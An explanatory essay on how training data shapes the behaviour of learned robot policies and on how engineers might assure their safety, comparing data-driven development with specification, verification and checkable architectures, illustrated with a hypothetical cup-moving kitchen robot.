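# How training data shapes the behaviour of learned robots, and how that behaviour can be assured

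## From written rules to learned behaviour

A learned robot is controlled by a neural network trained on recorded examples, whereas an older machine would follow instructions that an engineer wrote for each case. Engineers call this network a policy. As Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* explains, a policy maps inputs (sensor readings, the state of the robot's joints, a person's instruction) to robot actions. Robot makers such as Figure and Unitree now build their machines around such policies.

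The change from written rules to learned behaviour matters for safety because engineers have traditionally gained confidence in a machine by writing down what it must do and then checking the machine against the text. A large trained policy consists of millions or billions of numbers, none of which corresponds to a sentence that anyone could check. The robot's behaviour depends largely on which examples its makers collected, and in what proportions.

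For example, a kitchen robot's only job might be to move cups from a table to a rack. A company could write rules for how the robot does this or train it on data.

### The cup robot from a specification

The old way begins with a requirement: the robot shall move every cup on the table to a free place on the rack, without breaking a cup or hurting anyone. Nobody can program from that sentence directly. Engineers break it into narrower requirements until each one is precise enough to code and to test, and the resulting document is the specification. Part of it might look like this (the numbers are only illustrative):

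| Detailed requirement | Code | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Locate each cup to within 5 mm | Routine that fits a cylinder to the depth image | Place 50 cups at measured points and compare |
| Grip with 3 to 8 newtons | Force controller with an upper limit | Close the gripper on a force gauge 100 times |
| Stop within 0.2 seconds when a hand comes within 30 cm | Proximity check before every movement | Bring in a dummy hand at several speeds and time the stop |
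| Let go only when the rack bears the cup's weight | Release rule tied to the wrist sensor | Offer free, occupied and missing rack places |

Because the entries in each row are linked, an engineer whose robot crushes a paper cup can trace the accident to the force controller, and from there to the requirement of 3 to 8 newtons, and discover that whoever wrote it had china in mind. The engineer can then fix the problem by adding a line to the specification, with its own code and test.

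The weakness is in the first row. A cylinder is a poor description of a cup that is wet, stacked or half hidden behind a kettle. People recognise cups easily but find it very hard to write down how they do it, and learning from examples means they don't have to.

### The cup robot from demonstrations

In the new approach, a person teaches the robot a task by steering its arm through it by remote control. Many times a second, a computer stores a pair: what the cameras and joint sensors register (the observation) and what the person commands (the action). The recording of one run through the task is called a demonstration. At 50 pairs a second, a 20-second demonstration yields 1,000 pairs, and 500 such demonstrations yield half a million.

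Training then adjusts the policy until its output for each recorded observation comes close to the recorded action. This is behaviour cloning. For a policy $\pi_\theta$ with adjustable numbers $\theta$, and $N$ recorded pairs $(o_i, a_i)$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(o_i),\, a_i\big),$$

where the loss $\ell$ measures how far the predicted action lies from the recorded one, for instance as the squared distance between two gripper positions. After training, the company installs the policy and the robot starts moving cups.

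That formula is worth a closer look, since it is the nearest thing the learned robot has to a specification. Suppose one sorts the recorded pairs by situation, and situation $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of them. The same average becomes

$$\sum_k p_k\, L_k(\theta),$$

with $L_k$ the mean loss in situation $k$. Let 98 per cent of the pairs show dry mugs and 2 per cent wet glasses. Cutting the loss on wet glasses from 1.0 to 0.5 then lowers the total by 0.01, and an improvement about fifty times smaller on dry mugs does the same. (A large network can often fit both, so the weighting bites mainly where training stops early or where mugs and glasses look alike to the camera.)

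If no demonstration shows a cup with a child's hand around it, the training objective does not depend on what the policy does in that situation. The policy will still output some movement, because a neural network computes an output for any image. Whether the arm waits or grasps depends on how the network generalises from the images in the demonstrations.

The objective also contains no term for harm. It penalises a one-centimetre prediction error next to a face as much as one over an empty table, unless the developers weight the two differently. The closest equivalent to a requirement not to hurt anyone is the fact that nobody got hurt in the recordings.

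### Why small errors grow

The average covers situations that the human demonstrator reached, but the installed policy has to act in situations that its own earlier actions produced. If the gripper drifts 3 mm to the left of any recorded path, the camera image becomes slightly unfamiliar, so the next prediction is slightly worse and the drift may grow. Researchers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the situations in training and those in use. A new kitchen or a dim lamp can cause one, and so can the robot's own actions.

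Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a number on the danger. Suppose that, in situations the expert visits, the policy departs from the expert's action with probability $\epsilon$. Suppose also that the task lasts $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Writing $J$ for the expected total cost, and $\pi^*$ for the expert, their bound is

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

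The bound grows with the square of $T$ because a first mistake can come at any of $T$ steps and can spoil up to $T$ steps after it. With $\epsilon$ at 0.001 and a task of 100 steps, independent mistakes would add 0.1 to the expected cost, while the bound on the added cost is 10. Doubling the task's length doubles the first figure and quadruples the second. At 1,000 steps, even failure at every step would fall within the bound, so it is uninformative.

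This is a worst case, not a prediction for the cup robot, whose small drifts may well correct themselves. However, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some problems do show the quadratic growth.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), is to collect the expert's corrections in the situations that the policy reaches:

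1. Train a first policy on ordinary demonstrations.
2. Run that policy and store the situations it gets into.
3. Have the expert supply the right action for each of them.
4. Add these pairs to all the earlier data, train again and go back to step 2.

After enough rounds, the developers keep the policy that performs best in validation. The bound on the extra cost improves to about $uT\epsilon_N$, where $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy on all the situations gathered, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the bound grows in proportion to $T$. If recovery is impossible, $u$ can grow with $T$ and the improvement disappears.

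This condition matters a good deal for the cup robot. An expert can rescue a mug gripped off-centre but not a glass that has already shattered on the floor, and safety engineers worry most about irreversible mistakes like this. The method also requires running an imperfect policy and letting it make mistakes. Ross and colleagues tried it on a kart-racing game, Super Mario Bros. and handwriting recognition, where mistakes do no physical damage.

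Practice has changed since these two results. Most recent policies for robot arms predict a block of future movements at once, called an action chunk. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, reports that this reduces compounding error. But the underlying problem persists. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studies robots with a safety filter, which alters a dangerous action before the arm carries it out, and reports that the filter's corrections can push the robot into situations that the demonstrations never covered.

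### Vision-language-action models

A company building the cup robot today would probably start with a vision-language-action model instead of training a policy from scratch. Such a model is a policy built on a network that has already learned from images and text on the web. Google announced the first, RT-2, in July 2023. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* describes a test in which researchers told the robot to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift. It carried the can to her photograph, although she had not appeared in any robot recording. Similarly, the cup robot's network would have linked the word "mug" to many mugs before anyone made a demonstration.

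*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example, a model of the same name from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The model has about 5 billion parameters, including 860 million in a smaller network that generates the movements. It takes in images from up to four cameras (with a few seconds of history), the robot's joint positions and a written instruction. It can also take generated pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later. It outputs a chunk of 50 movements, which lasts one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, and the model then computes a new chunk.

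For all this machinery, the training objective is a close relative of the cup robot's. Training maximises, approximately, the average over the dataset of

$$\log \pi_\theta(\text{recorded movements} \mid \text{observations, context}),$$

so the remarks about rare and absent situations carry over.

Ai and colleagues train on failed and clumsy attempts as well as good ones. A policy that simply imitated them all would blend the good with the bad, so they give the policy labels as context for each recording. The labels record how fast it went, how good it was on a scale of 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake in that segment. In use, the operators always set quality to 5 and mistake to false, which steers the policy towards movements like those that annotators rated highly. These settings do not block mistakes, so they are not a safety limit.

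Instructions also give less control over a robot than they appear to. If every recording of a rack shows the robot putting cups on it, a policy may keep putting them there even when someone asks for them back. Ai and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to datasets in which the robot always did the same thing in a given scene.

### Where the recordings come from

Developers could train language models on text from the web, but *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) points out that no comparable public stock of robot data exists. Developers have to produce this data, and each method of producing it leaves something out.

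Teleoperation, the remote control of a real robot, produces recordings that fit the machine exactly. But every hour of recording occupies both a robot and a person, the operator often can't feel the object in the gripper, and, as Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful. A cheaper way is to send people into real kitchens with a hand-held gripper that has a camera on it, and no robot. First-person video of people at work is cheaper still, but it contains no robot commands. *One Policy, Many Embodiments (2026)* detects the wrist and the grasp in each frame and turns their motion into substitute actions. Simulation can supply any number of scenes, in which a programmer sets the weight and friction of every cup. Robots also produce data as they work. π0.7's training set includes the attempts of earlier models and the moments when a person stepped in.

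Developers usually combine these sources in stages. They first pretrain the model on a broad collection, then train it on a smaller set closer to the intended robot and task, a step often called fine-tuning. Xiaomi (2026) pretrained Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on 100,000 hours of hand-held recordings from more than 1,700 settings. For the later stage it used, among other data, over 7,200 hours that it had recorded with real robots in homes.

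Different companies can carry out the two stages. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a service that lets a developer upload recordings, fine-tune the company's model on them and run the result over the internet. If the cup robot's maker used this service, it would know its own few hundred demonstrations well, but it would know only what the supplier chose to disclose about the far larger pretraining set.

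Peng, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *PRIME W0*, report a complete mixture for their model: about 10,000 hours, with 60 per cent from teleoperation, 30 per cent from hand-held grippers and 10 per cent from simulation. They give a reason for each part. Teleoperation is the main source of expert-quality movement. The hand-held recordings add variety of place but lack the view from a fixed outside camera, so during training the team hides that view at random to make the policy work without it. Simulation fills in long tasks and tasks with a lot of contact, which are expensive to record. Set beside two other models, the recipe looks far from standard:

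| Hours of data | Real robots | Hand-held devices | Human video | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | about 6,000 | about 3,000 | – | about 1,000 |
| *One Policy, Many Embodiments* | 266 | – | 2,340 | 3,768 |
| Xiaomi, main sources | over 7,200 | 100,000 | – | – |

Real robots account for 60 per cent of one mixture and about 4 per cent of another. Data mixtures usually can't be compared even this well, because a large share of papers describe their data in incompatible units or give no quantity, as Kadam and Parsa found when they tried to tabulate it. Hours are also only a rough guide to the shares $p_k$ in the objective, since developers can sample a source out of proportion to its size.

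Peng and colleagues tested their own robots and measured a success rate of 93.7 per cent for picking up and placing an object, the task closest to moving cups, and 61.8 per cent for grasping small objects. So roughly one pick-and-place attempt in sixteen failed. Nobody could have calculated that figure from the proportions 60, 30 and 10, or used them to predict which attempts would fail.

### Three views of what follows

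People who agree on everything so far still disagree about what would justify putting the cup robot in a kitchen with a family in it. Some think data and measured performance are enough, so developers should collect data widely, test the robot extensively, and judge it by how often it succeeds. Those who favour specification and verification think someone must still write down what the robot must and must not do, and check the finished system against that text. Others would apply engineering discipline to the training set, with developers stating, justifying and checking its contents as they would a set of requirements.

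Much of the dispute depends on questions that experiment or calculation can at least partly settle. Judging a robot by its performance works only if a feasible number of trials can reveal rare and serious faults. Treating data as requirements works only if changing the data changes behaviour predictably, and if an engineer can trace a fault, such as a broken glass, to the recordings responsible. The case for specification depends on how much engineers can prove about a trained network, or enforce from outside it while the robot runs. A manufacturer also needs to know which of these kinds of evidence will satisfy standards and the law.

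## The case that data is the program

"Software 2.0" is a well-known statement of the view that data and measured performance are enough. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher then at Tesla, published the essay in November 2017, and it is about software in general. Software 1.0 is his term for code that people write instruction by instruction. For Software 2.0, people supply example inputs with the right outputs, and a computer searches for a neural network that reproduces those outputs. In this analogy, the dataset is the source code and training is the compiler, which turns source code into something a machine can run.

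This changes what programmers do. According to Full Stack Deep Learning's *Andrej Karpathy (Tesla)* (2019), a set of notes on a guest lecture, some label data and the others maintain the tools around the dataset. If the cup robot crushes paper cups, its maker records people picking up paper cups gently, adds those recordings to the dataset and trains the robot again, because there is no grip-force limit to edit.

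The comparison with a compiler is loose in one respect that matters for safety, because a dataset specifies the right output only for the inputs it contains, while a correct compiler preserves the meaning of the source code for every possible input.

### Why record instead of writing rules

*Science and Engineering for Learning Robots* (2021), a talk by a research scientist at Google, applied Karpathy's idea to kitchens. To make a robot spread jam on toast, a conventional programmer would write separate routines for holding the slice, scooping the jam, dropping it on the toast and spreading it. But someone may have unplugged the toaster, so the bread is still soft. The jar may be nearly empty, or the last slice of the loaf may lie crust side up. If every such case needs its own code, the programmer ends up writing a million lines to try to cover everything that can happen in a kitchen. A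 learned policy could instead learn to handle these cases from recordings of them.

The speaker said this was because people can't put most of their skills into words, which is also why the cup was hard to specify. The speaker claimed only that writing out all of reality by hand was hopeless, not that machine learning could do everything. That is a good argument against describing a whole task in words, but it doesn't rule out writing a much shorter list of things the robot must never do.

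In May 2025, ICRA, the largest robotics research conference, closed with a debate in Atlanta on whether "data will solve robotics and automation". *Science Robotics* published a written version that August, *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025). *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, an account from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, lists Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake as the speakers for data. Leslie Kaelbling, Aude Billard and Frank Park argued that mathematical models remain important, and Animesh Garg argued for combining the two.

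Rus accepted that physics-based models work well where engineers control the environment, but argued that they cannot handle folding laundry or working safely beside a person on an assembly line. Her group has volunteers wear sensors while they chop vegetables and pour liquids, partly to capture rare but critical events that a programmer would not have thought to model.

Tedrake based his argument on what trained robots already do. He showed a two-armed robot with simple grippers that had learned to core and slice apples and adjusted to fruit of different sizes and firmness. Engineers used to program recovery from mistakes by hand, but as his team added demonstrations from more tasks, the robot began to recover without such code.

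An example like this proves that learning can produce a skill, but measuring how dependable that skill is requires counted trials. It also doesn't show that learned control is better for every task. The Google scientist, a firm supporter, admitted in 2021 that classical methods still did better on some.

The argument also applies to improving a robot that already works. According to the same talk, researchers on Tesla's driver-assistance system found that giving an unchanged network ten times more data helped more than any incremental change to the model. If data drives performance, developers should focus their effort on data.

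Those who hold this view also believe that a robot can be trusted once it has succeeded often enough in varied enough conditions, even if no one can explain how it works. Rus and Tedrake pointed out that people built sailing ships, engines and aeroplanes before they understood the science behind them. But early aviators gained much of their practical knowledge by crashing. Moreover, the apples and the Tesla result are evidence only about how to improve a robot, not about when it is safe.

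### How far developers act on it

Cheaper equipment has helped the case for data as much as any argument. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a newsletter essay by a roboticist who used to favour planned, modular systems, credits two inventions, a low-cost remote-control rig called ALOHA and a hand-held gripper called UMI. A complete mobile ALOHA kit with four arms costs a little over $30,000, about what a single research arm used to cost. The essay sides with data but warns that a large dataset can still be a bad one, and that finding and curating the right examples is hard.

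The company Generalist has gone a long way down this road. It sent thousands of wearable grippers to people around the world, who put them on to tie zip ties or open bags of chips, as The Daily Upside's *Can $2 Billion Startup Generalist AI Solve the Robot Training Conundrum?* describes. Generalist's *GEN-1*, the company's announcement of April 2026, puts the resulting dataset at over half a million hours. (The Daily Upside, writing in June, still called 500,000 hours a goal.) Pretraining used no robot data at all, and each task then took about one hour of robot recordings. The company reports that GEN-1 folded T-shirts 86 times in a row and packed blocks over 1,800 times in a row without anyone stepping in. For three tasks it also published a comparison with its previous model, GEN-0:

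| Success rate, company's figures | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding a box | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing a phone | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The rise in the average from 19 per cent in the first column to 64 per cent in the second is the better evidence for the data view, because it compares one model with and without pretraining. As well as adding data between GEN-0 and GEN-1, Generalist added computing power, improved the algorithms, let the robot learn from its own attempts and changed how the model computes its movements in use. The company prefers to call GEN-1 a system, and says that not every task it tried reached 99 per cent.

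Its successor needs even less data to attempt a new task. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, reports giving the model one recording, 3 to 12 seconds long, of a task such as opening a jar. With no further training, the robot succeeded in 59 per cent of attempts on average across ten short tasks. Ten small training updates on five minutes of data per task raised this to 83 per cent and changed the network's weights by less than 0.15 per cent. Generalist infers that fine-tuning slightly rearranges what the model has already learned. If so, nearly all of what Karpathy would call the source code for a new task is in the pretraining data, and a customer who supplies only the last five minutes of data contributes very little of it.

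Dyna Robotics (2026) pretrained its model DYNA-2 on over a million hours of first-person video of people, again without robot data, and announced that performance improves "smoothly and predictably with every added hour". The newsletter article *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* discusses the company's technical report. Dyna trained versions of the model on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million hours of video, then trained each on robot data for 14 tasks. Their overall scores were 20, 28, 45 and 53 per cent, respectively.

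On one of the company's tasks, turning a key in a lockbox, the robot scored 0 per cent with every version up to 100,000 hours and 90 per cent with the largest. The average score was fairly predictable, but the earlier scores on this task gave no sign of the jump. Dyna designed, ran and scored these tests itself.

Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026) reports that Nvidia trained GR00T 2 on 402,730 hours of video from head-mounted cameras, plus about 34,000 hours from hand-held grippers and remote-controlled robots. On 50 tasks that the robot had not practised, Nvidia reports an average success rate of 40 per cent with no demonstration, 71 per cent with one and 95 per cent with five. But the company chose those 50 from tasks on which the model had already passed 80 per cent after five demonstrations, so the 95 per cent figure is a poor guide to how it would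 perform on a task chosen at random.

When Physical Intelligence helped companies adapt its models, each job posed a different problem, such as an inside-out garment or an ingredient that would not stay in a scoop. The solution was nearly always to collect demonstrations, train the model, test it on the robot, and use the failures to decide what to record next. In October 2026, the company opened a service that lets customers run this loop themselves. One customer, Almond, spent four days using it to train a robot to remove rough edges from parts for more robots. A partner called Actor uses the company's technology on a wheel loader that has nobody in the cab and fills dump trucks in Utah.

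This loop is a looser, commercial version of DAgger, because people mostly record more data on whatever went wrong instead of correcting the policy in every situation it reached.

### Failures as gaps in the data

On this view, a failure means the dataset lacks something, and the fix is to add it. Suppose the cup robot reaches for a cup that a child is holding. Its maker records operators waiting for the child to let go, in many kitchens and with many children, then retrains the robot. Nobody has to define a child's hand in code. The approach is attractive for faults of this kind, and it may well handle unusual cases better than a written rule would.

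The idea that data is the program fits less well when a robot does something nobody showed it. Generalist fine-tuned GEN-1.5 to put a block into a bowl, then covered the bowl with a sheet of paper. The robot took the paper off, put the block in and sometimes put the paper back, although the task recordings contained no such paper and, as far as the company knows, neither did the pretraining data. This is impressive in a test, but in a kitchen a robot might remove a saucer that someone had put on a cup to keep their tea warm.

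Generalist conceded when it announced GEN-1 that success also depends on what a robot "should not do", and that unplanned behaviour can be a liability. Developers can record bad attempts and label them as mistakes, as Ai and colleagues did for π0.7, but they can do this only for mistakes they have seen or imagined.

Even for plain gaps, the loop makes a robot safe only if developers find the gaps before anyone gets hurt. If a dangerous situation comes up once in 100,000 cup movements, ten laboratory robots each moving 200 cups a day would meet it about once in 50 days, while a thousand home robots each moving 20 cups a day would meet it about every five days. The loop therefore finds rare gaps fastest once the robots are already among people. That is tolerable when a failure ruins a slice of toast, but much less so when the robot is a wheel loader. A company can start with harmless jobs or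 keep a person watching, but then part of the safety comes from those precautions and not from the data.

Someone also has to notice the failure. Dyna Robotics compared DYNA-2 with its predecessor, DYNA-1, in real-world tests. Both completed the task 99.9 per cent of the time, but DYNA-2's work met the customer's quality standard 1.55 times as often. DYNA-1's pass rate was therefore at most 65 per cent, since DYNA-2's could not exceed 100, and more than a third of DYNA-1's attempts completed the task but failed the quality standard. A developer who counted only completed tasks would have seen almost nothing to fix. The two measures are easy to confuse. The first version of Dyna Robotics' announcement, which the company corrected the same day, presented the ratio of 1.55 as a difference in completed tasks. Measured performance means little until someone has written down what counts as success,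 and that definition is already a small specification.

The loop also works only if new data leaves old skills intact. In the earlier example of 98 per cent dry mugs and 2 per cent wet glasses, suppose the maker responds to some breakages by increasing the number of glass recordings tenfold. The mugs' share of the training objective falls from 98 to 83 per cent, even though the mug recordings are unchanged. Training then adjusts the same network for both tasks. The robot may get better at both or slightly worse at mugs, and the maker can find out only by testing it again. A change to ordinary code can also break something that worked before, but an engineer can see which lines changed and what depends on them.

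The Google scientist of 2021 had run into several such problems at work. Recordings reflect the software that was running when people made them, so when colleagues replaced the routine that turns a gripper position into joint angles, old recordings no longer matched the robot. In one demonstration, the robot did nothing for five minutes, probably because the operator had forgotten to stop recording. Such a mistake can ruin training even when the code is correct. *Science and Engineering for Learning Robots* recommends replaying the recorded commands on the robot before training to check that they do the task. It also recommends testing each link in the loop separately: from data to model, from model to predictions, from predictions to a real-world score, and from the score back to new data.

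The talk left open how to verify a system whose data and code both keep changing. Buying the base model from a supplier makes this harder, because the customer no longer controls when the model changes. Physical Intelligence advertises that it can rapidly update the models behind its service. A cup-robot maker that fine-tunes on a new version has to repeat all its tests, because the old results came from a different network.

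## The case for specification and verification

Conventional safety engineers deal with changes to a system by keeping a written record, which shows them what to test again.

The record begins with hazard analysis, in which engineers list the ways the machine could hurt someone. For example, the cup robot's gripper could close on a finger. The engineers derive a safety requirement from this hazard, such as a limit on grip force, then break it down and link it to code and tests, as in the cup robot's specification. Someone who did not write the code then reviews the evidence. If a colleague later replaces the force controller, the record shows which hazards to reassess. It also shows where to focus effort, since a faulty force limit can break a finger, while a badly chosen rack place only leaves the cups untidy. Engineers assemble the record into a safety case, an argument that the robot is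 safe enough for a stated use.

### The 4+1 principles

Software standards for aircraft, railways and cars differ a good deal in their terms and detailed demands. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly (2013), in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, argue that the same few principles underlie all of them:

1. Engineers define safety requirements for the ways in which the software could contribute to a hazard.
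2. These requirements keep their intent as engineers break them down.
3. The finished software satisfies them.
4. Engineers find and deal with hazardous behaviour of the software, including behaviour that nobody intended.

A further principle, the "+1", is that the more the software contributes to the risk, the more confidence engineers need that it meets the other four.

Banks and Ashmore (2019), in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, concluded that machine learning as then practised could arguably meet only the first principle and the "+1". They give their reasons in a single sentence, so we will work through them for the cup robot.

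The first principle still holds because engineers analyse hazards before they look inside the software. Some infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient's body, registered one key press as several, so a rate of 10 mL an hour could become 100. Engineers can require that one press enters one digit whether the software was programmed or trained. The principle is harder to meet in a home than on a production line, though. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) points out that certification often assumes a finite list of hazards that engineers can complete beforehand and that never changes. All of these assumptions are harder to justify for a robot that helps people at home.

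A 1993 accident at Warsaw shows what can happen when a specification doesn't capture what engineers intended. An Airbus A320 must not deploy its spoilers or thrust reversers in the air, so engineers had to define "on the ground" in terms a computer could check. In simplified form, the spoilers needed either more than 12 tons on each main landing gear or wheels turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers needed the weight condition to be met. A Lufthansa crew landed in heavy rain with the aircraft banked to the right, so only one main landing gear carried weight, and its wheels slid over the water instead of spinning up to 72 knots. The software worked as specified, as Hawkins and colleagues stress, and activated neither system. The aircraft hit an embankment, and two of the 70 people on board died.

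People can also die because of a badly written specification, but an engineer can read those two conditions, see why they failed in that landing and write better ones. For a learned policy, the breakdown of requirements stops at a sentence such as "do not grip a hand". Nobody writes the detailed requirements below it, and the training data takes their place. An engineer could read through half a million pairs of images and commands and still not know whether they preserve the intent of that sentence.

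For the third principle, engineers lack good ways to check the result. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, worked out how much of ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics and software, would still apply to machine learning. They weighted the standard's methods by how strongly it recommends them:

| What engineers have | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
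|---|---|---|
| A specification, but software they cannot interpret | 26% | 97% |
| Software they can interpret, but no specification | 50% | 52% |

The standard classes inspection and formal proof as verification, and counts testing separately. A neural policy usually lacks both a specification and an interpretable implementation. Salay and Czarnecki give no figures for policies that lack both, but the figures can't be higher than 26 and 52 per cent.

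The fourth principle concerns behaviour that nobody intended. In 2005, a Boeing 777 flying from Perth produced false warnings and dangerous autopilot commands. One of its accelerometers had failed four years earlier, and the software had rightly stopped using it. But a restart erased the record of that failure, so when the backup failed, the software started using the broken sensor again. The pilot landed safely. The behaviour followed from a design decision that a reviewer could have examined.

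Learned robots have design decisions of this kind too. A robot running π0.7, for instance, carries out each chunk of movement for 0.3 to 0.5 seconds before a new one takes over. If a hand appears just after a chunk starts, the arm can't react to it until the next one. A reviewer can see from this that the policy alone would fail the cup robot's requirement to stop within 0.2 seconds. However, much of what a policy does doesn't follow from any decision a reviewer could list. For example, nobody at Generalist decided that the company's robot should take a sheet of paper off a bowl.

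Banks and Ashmore seem too optimistic about the "+1" principle. An engineer can work out how much confidence a cup robot needs, but reaching it takes evidence on the other principles, which is missing for most of them. Hawkins and colleagues describe two systems whose makers reached the confidence they needed in different ways. The computers that fly the Boeing 777 have no fallback, so its makers used triple redundancy and extensive verification, including mathematical proofs. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, a hard-wired system protects the reactor if the computerised one fails. Because the two systems fail independently, engineers need less evidence about the software. Nobody can yet produce Boeing's kind of evidence for a policy with 5 billion parameters, but a robot maker could add a simple, independent safeguard, as at Sizewell B.

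### Specifying part of the behaviour

Salay and Czarnecki propose that engineers decide at the start of development whether a safety requirement can be specified completely. If it can, they must program it instead of using machine learning. "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" can be specified completely because radar and laser sensors can measure obstacles, but "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" can't, because nobody has a complete definition of a pedestrian. For this reason, Salay and Czarnecki don't want to ban machine learning from cars, though they don't accept a training set as a substitute for a specification.

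Sometimes a stricter requirement is easier to specify. A car that avoids every obstacle also avoids every pedestrian, so the requirement doesn't have to define a pedestrian. This works because a car shouldn't touch anything. The cup robot has to touch cups, so it must be able to tell a cup from a hand.

For the functions that must be learned, Salay and Czarnecki ask for the strongest partial specification that engineers can write. One form pairs a precondition with a postcondition. For a function $F$ and any input $I$,

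$$I \text{ satisfies } pre \;\Rightarrow\; (I, F(I)) \text{ satisfies } post.$$

For the cup robot, $pre$ might be that the gripper holds a full mug, and $post$ that the commanded tilt stays below 10 degrees. This specification leaves open where the mug goes, but it covers every mug and kitchen, including those that no one recorded. A specification can also be an invariance, $F(g(I)) = F(I)$, where $g$ changes something that should not matter, such as the wallpaper colour. Developers can use such constraints to check training data, penalise violations during training, examine the finished network and catch bad outputs while the robot runs.

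The method has a limit that Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. An engineer can write in formal logic that anything with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, properly connected and standing, is a pedestrian. To apply this rule to an image, a computer needs definitions of "leg" and "head", which are no easier to write than a definition of "pedestrian".

Both the proposal and the percentages also depend on a conventional design in which only individual components are learned. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, advised against encouraging end-to-end learning, in which one network turns sensor data directly into commands. Any internal structure in such a network arises during training and can change arbitrarily if the training set changes slightly, so engineers have no stable parts for which to set requirements. Most vision-language-action models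 are end-to-end, and for them even 26 and 52 per cent are probably too optimistic.

### Architectures that engineers can check

The computer scientist Michael Fisher and his colleagues therefore focus on how to divide up the robot. *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots* (Fisher, Cardoso and colleagues, 2021) notes that if a single large network runs everything, engineers can verify it only as one component, and not in much depth. The paper recommends separate modules, with the important decisions gathered in one called a rational agent. The agent is a program with explicit beliefs, goals and intentions, so an engineer can find out why it chose an action. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) had already described this division, with an ordinary control system handling the fast reactions.

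Engineers can then choose a suitable method for each module. To check the agent in a simplified planetary rover, for example, they used a model checker, which searches all the states a program can reach. They used an automated theorem prover for the interface with the sensors, and a model checker for communication with the motors and other actuators.

In a cup robot built this way, a learned module might locate the cups and propose grasps, while a small agent decides whether to grasp. Suppose the agent must never start a grasp while it believes a person is touching the cup. If the agent has ten yes-or-no beliefs, a computer can check all 1,024 combinations almost instantly. With 30 beliefs, there are about a billion combinations. This growth, known as state explosion, is one reason to keep the agent small.

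The proof covers what the agent does given its beliefs. If the learned module fails to notice a child's fingers behind the handle, the agent will start the grasp without breaking its rule. Fisher and colleagues accept that engineers can verify that a system tries to make the right decision, but can never guarantee the effects of that decision in the world. They also restrict their paper to inspection robots because they consider physical contact with people and objects "complex and contentious". They mention one study of a robot handing an object to a person. In simulation, the gripper sometimes dropped the object, and in trials with people, the sensors sometimes missed what they should have detected. Engineers can then use such findings to correct the formal model.

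*Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (Luckcuck et al., 2021) gives similar advice for nuclear plants and other hazardous sites. It recommends using opaque machine learning only where necessary, and connecting it to the motors only through a simpler "governor" that checks its output. It also recommends keeping people away until the makers have shown that the robot cannot harm them under any circumstance, including a failure, but hardly any robot strong enough to lift a full kettle could meet that requirement.

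Banks and Ashmore warn that containing a learned component could cancel the benefit of using one. If the small agent takes over more of the decisions, its developers have to write down more about cups, hands and kitchens, and the difficulty of doing that was the reason for using learning.

### Models, and the 100,000-year data gap

At the 2025 ICRA debate, the speakers who defended models made a related argument. According to MIT CSAIL, Leslie Kaelbling warned that robots built without them may be "systems that work, until they suddenly don't". Aude Billard argued that real-world robot data is scarce while tasks vary endlessly, so collecting more data without any underlying structure risks producing brittle robots. Frank Park added that physics and biology supply principles of motion, force and compliance that data alone can't fully capture, and that a good model can guide which data to collect.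 Animesh Garg described robots that were trained only on raw data and struggled with unusual cases that a physics-based model could have predicted.

A physical model predicts how the arm will move, while a specification defines which movements are allowed. Verification needs both, because nobody can prove that an arm stops in time without knowing how quickly it brakes.

Ken Goldberg, who moderated the debate, made a different argument in an editorial published that August. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, starts from the text and images used to train large vision-language models, which a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view. The largest dataset of remotely controlled robots that he knew of held about one year of recordings, and many people and robots had collected it in under a year. Therefore

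$$\frac{100{,}000 \text{ years of data}}{1 \text{ year of data per year}} = 100{,}000 \text{ years}.$$

The calculation assumes that robots need as much data as vision-language models, that an hour of robot data is worth an hour of reading, and that collection never speeds up. It counts only recordings that combine video with robot commands. Developers' claims from 2026, converted at 8,766 hours to the year, put these assumptions to the test:

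| Developer | Kind of recording | Hours | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna Robotics | First-person video of people | over 1,000,000 | 114 |
| Generalist | Mainly wearable grippers | over 500,000 | 57 |
| Nvidia | Video from head-mounted cameras | 402,730 | 46 |
| Xiaomi | Hand-held grippers | 100,000 | 11 |
| Nvidia | Hand-held grippers and remote-controlled robots | about 34,000 | 4 |
| Xiaomi | Real robots in homes | over 7,200 | 0.8 |

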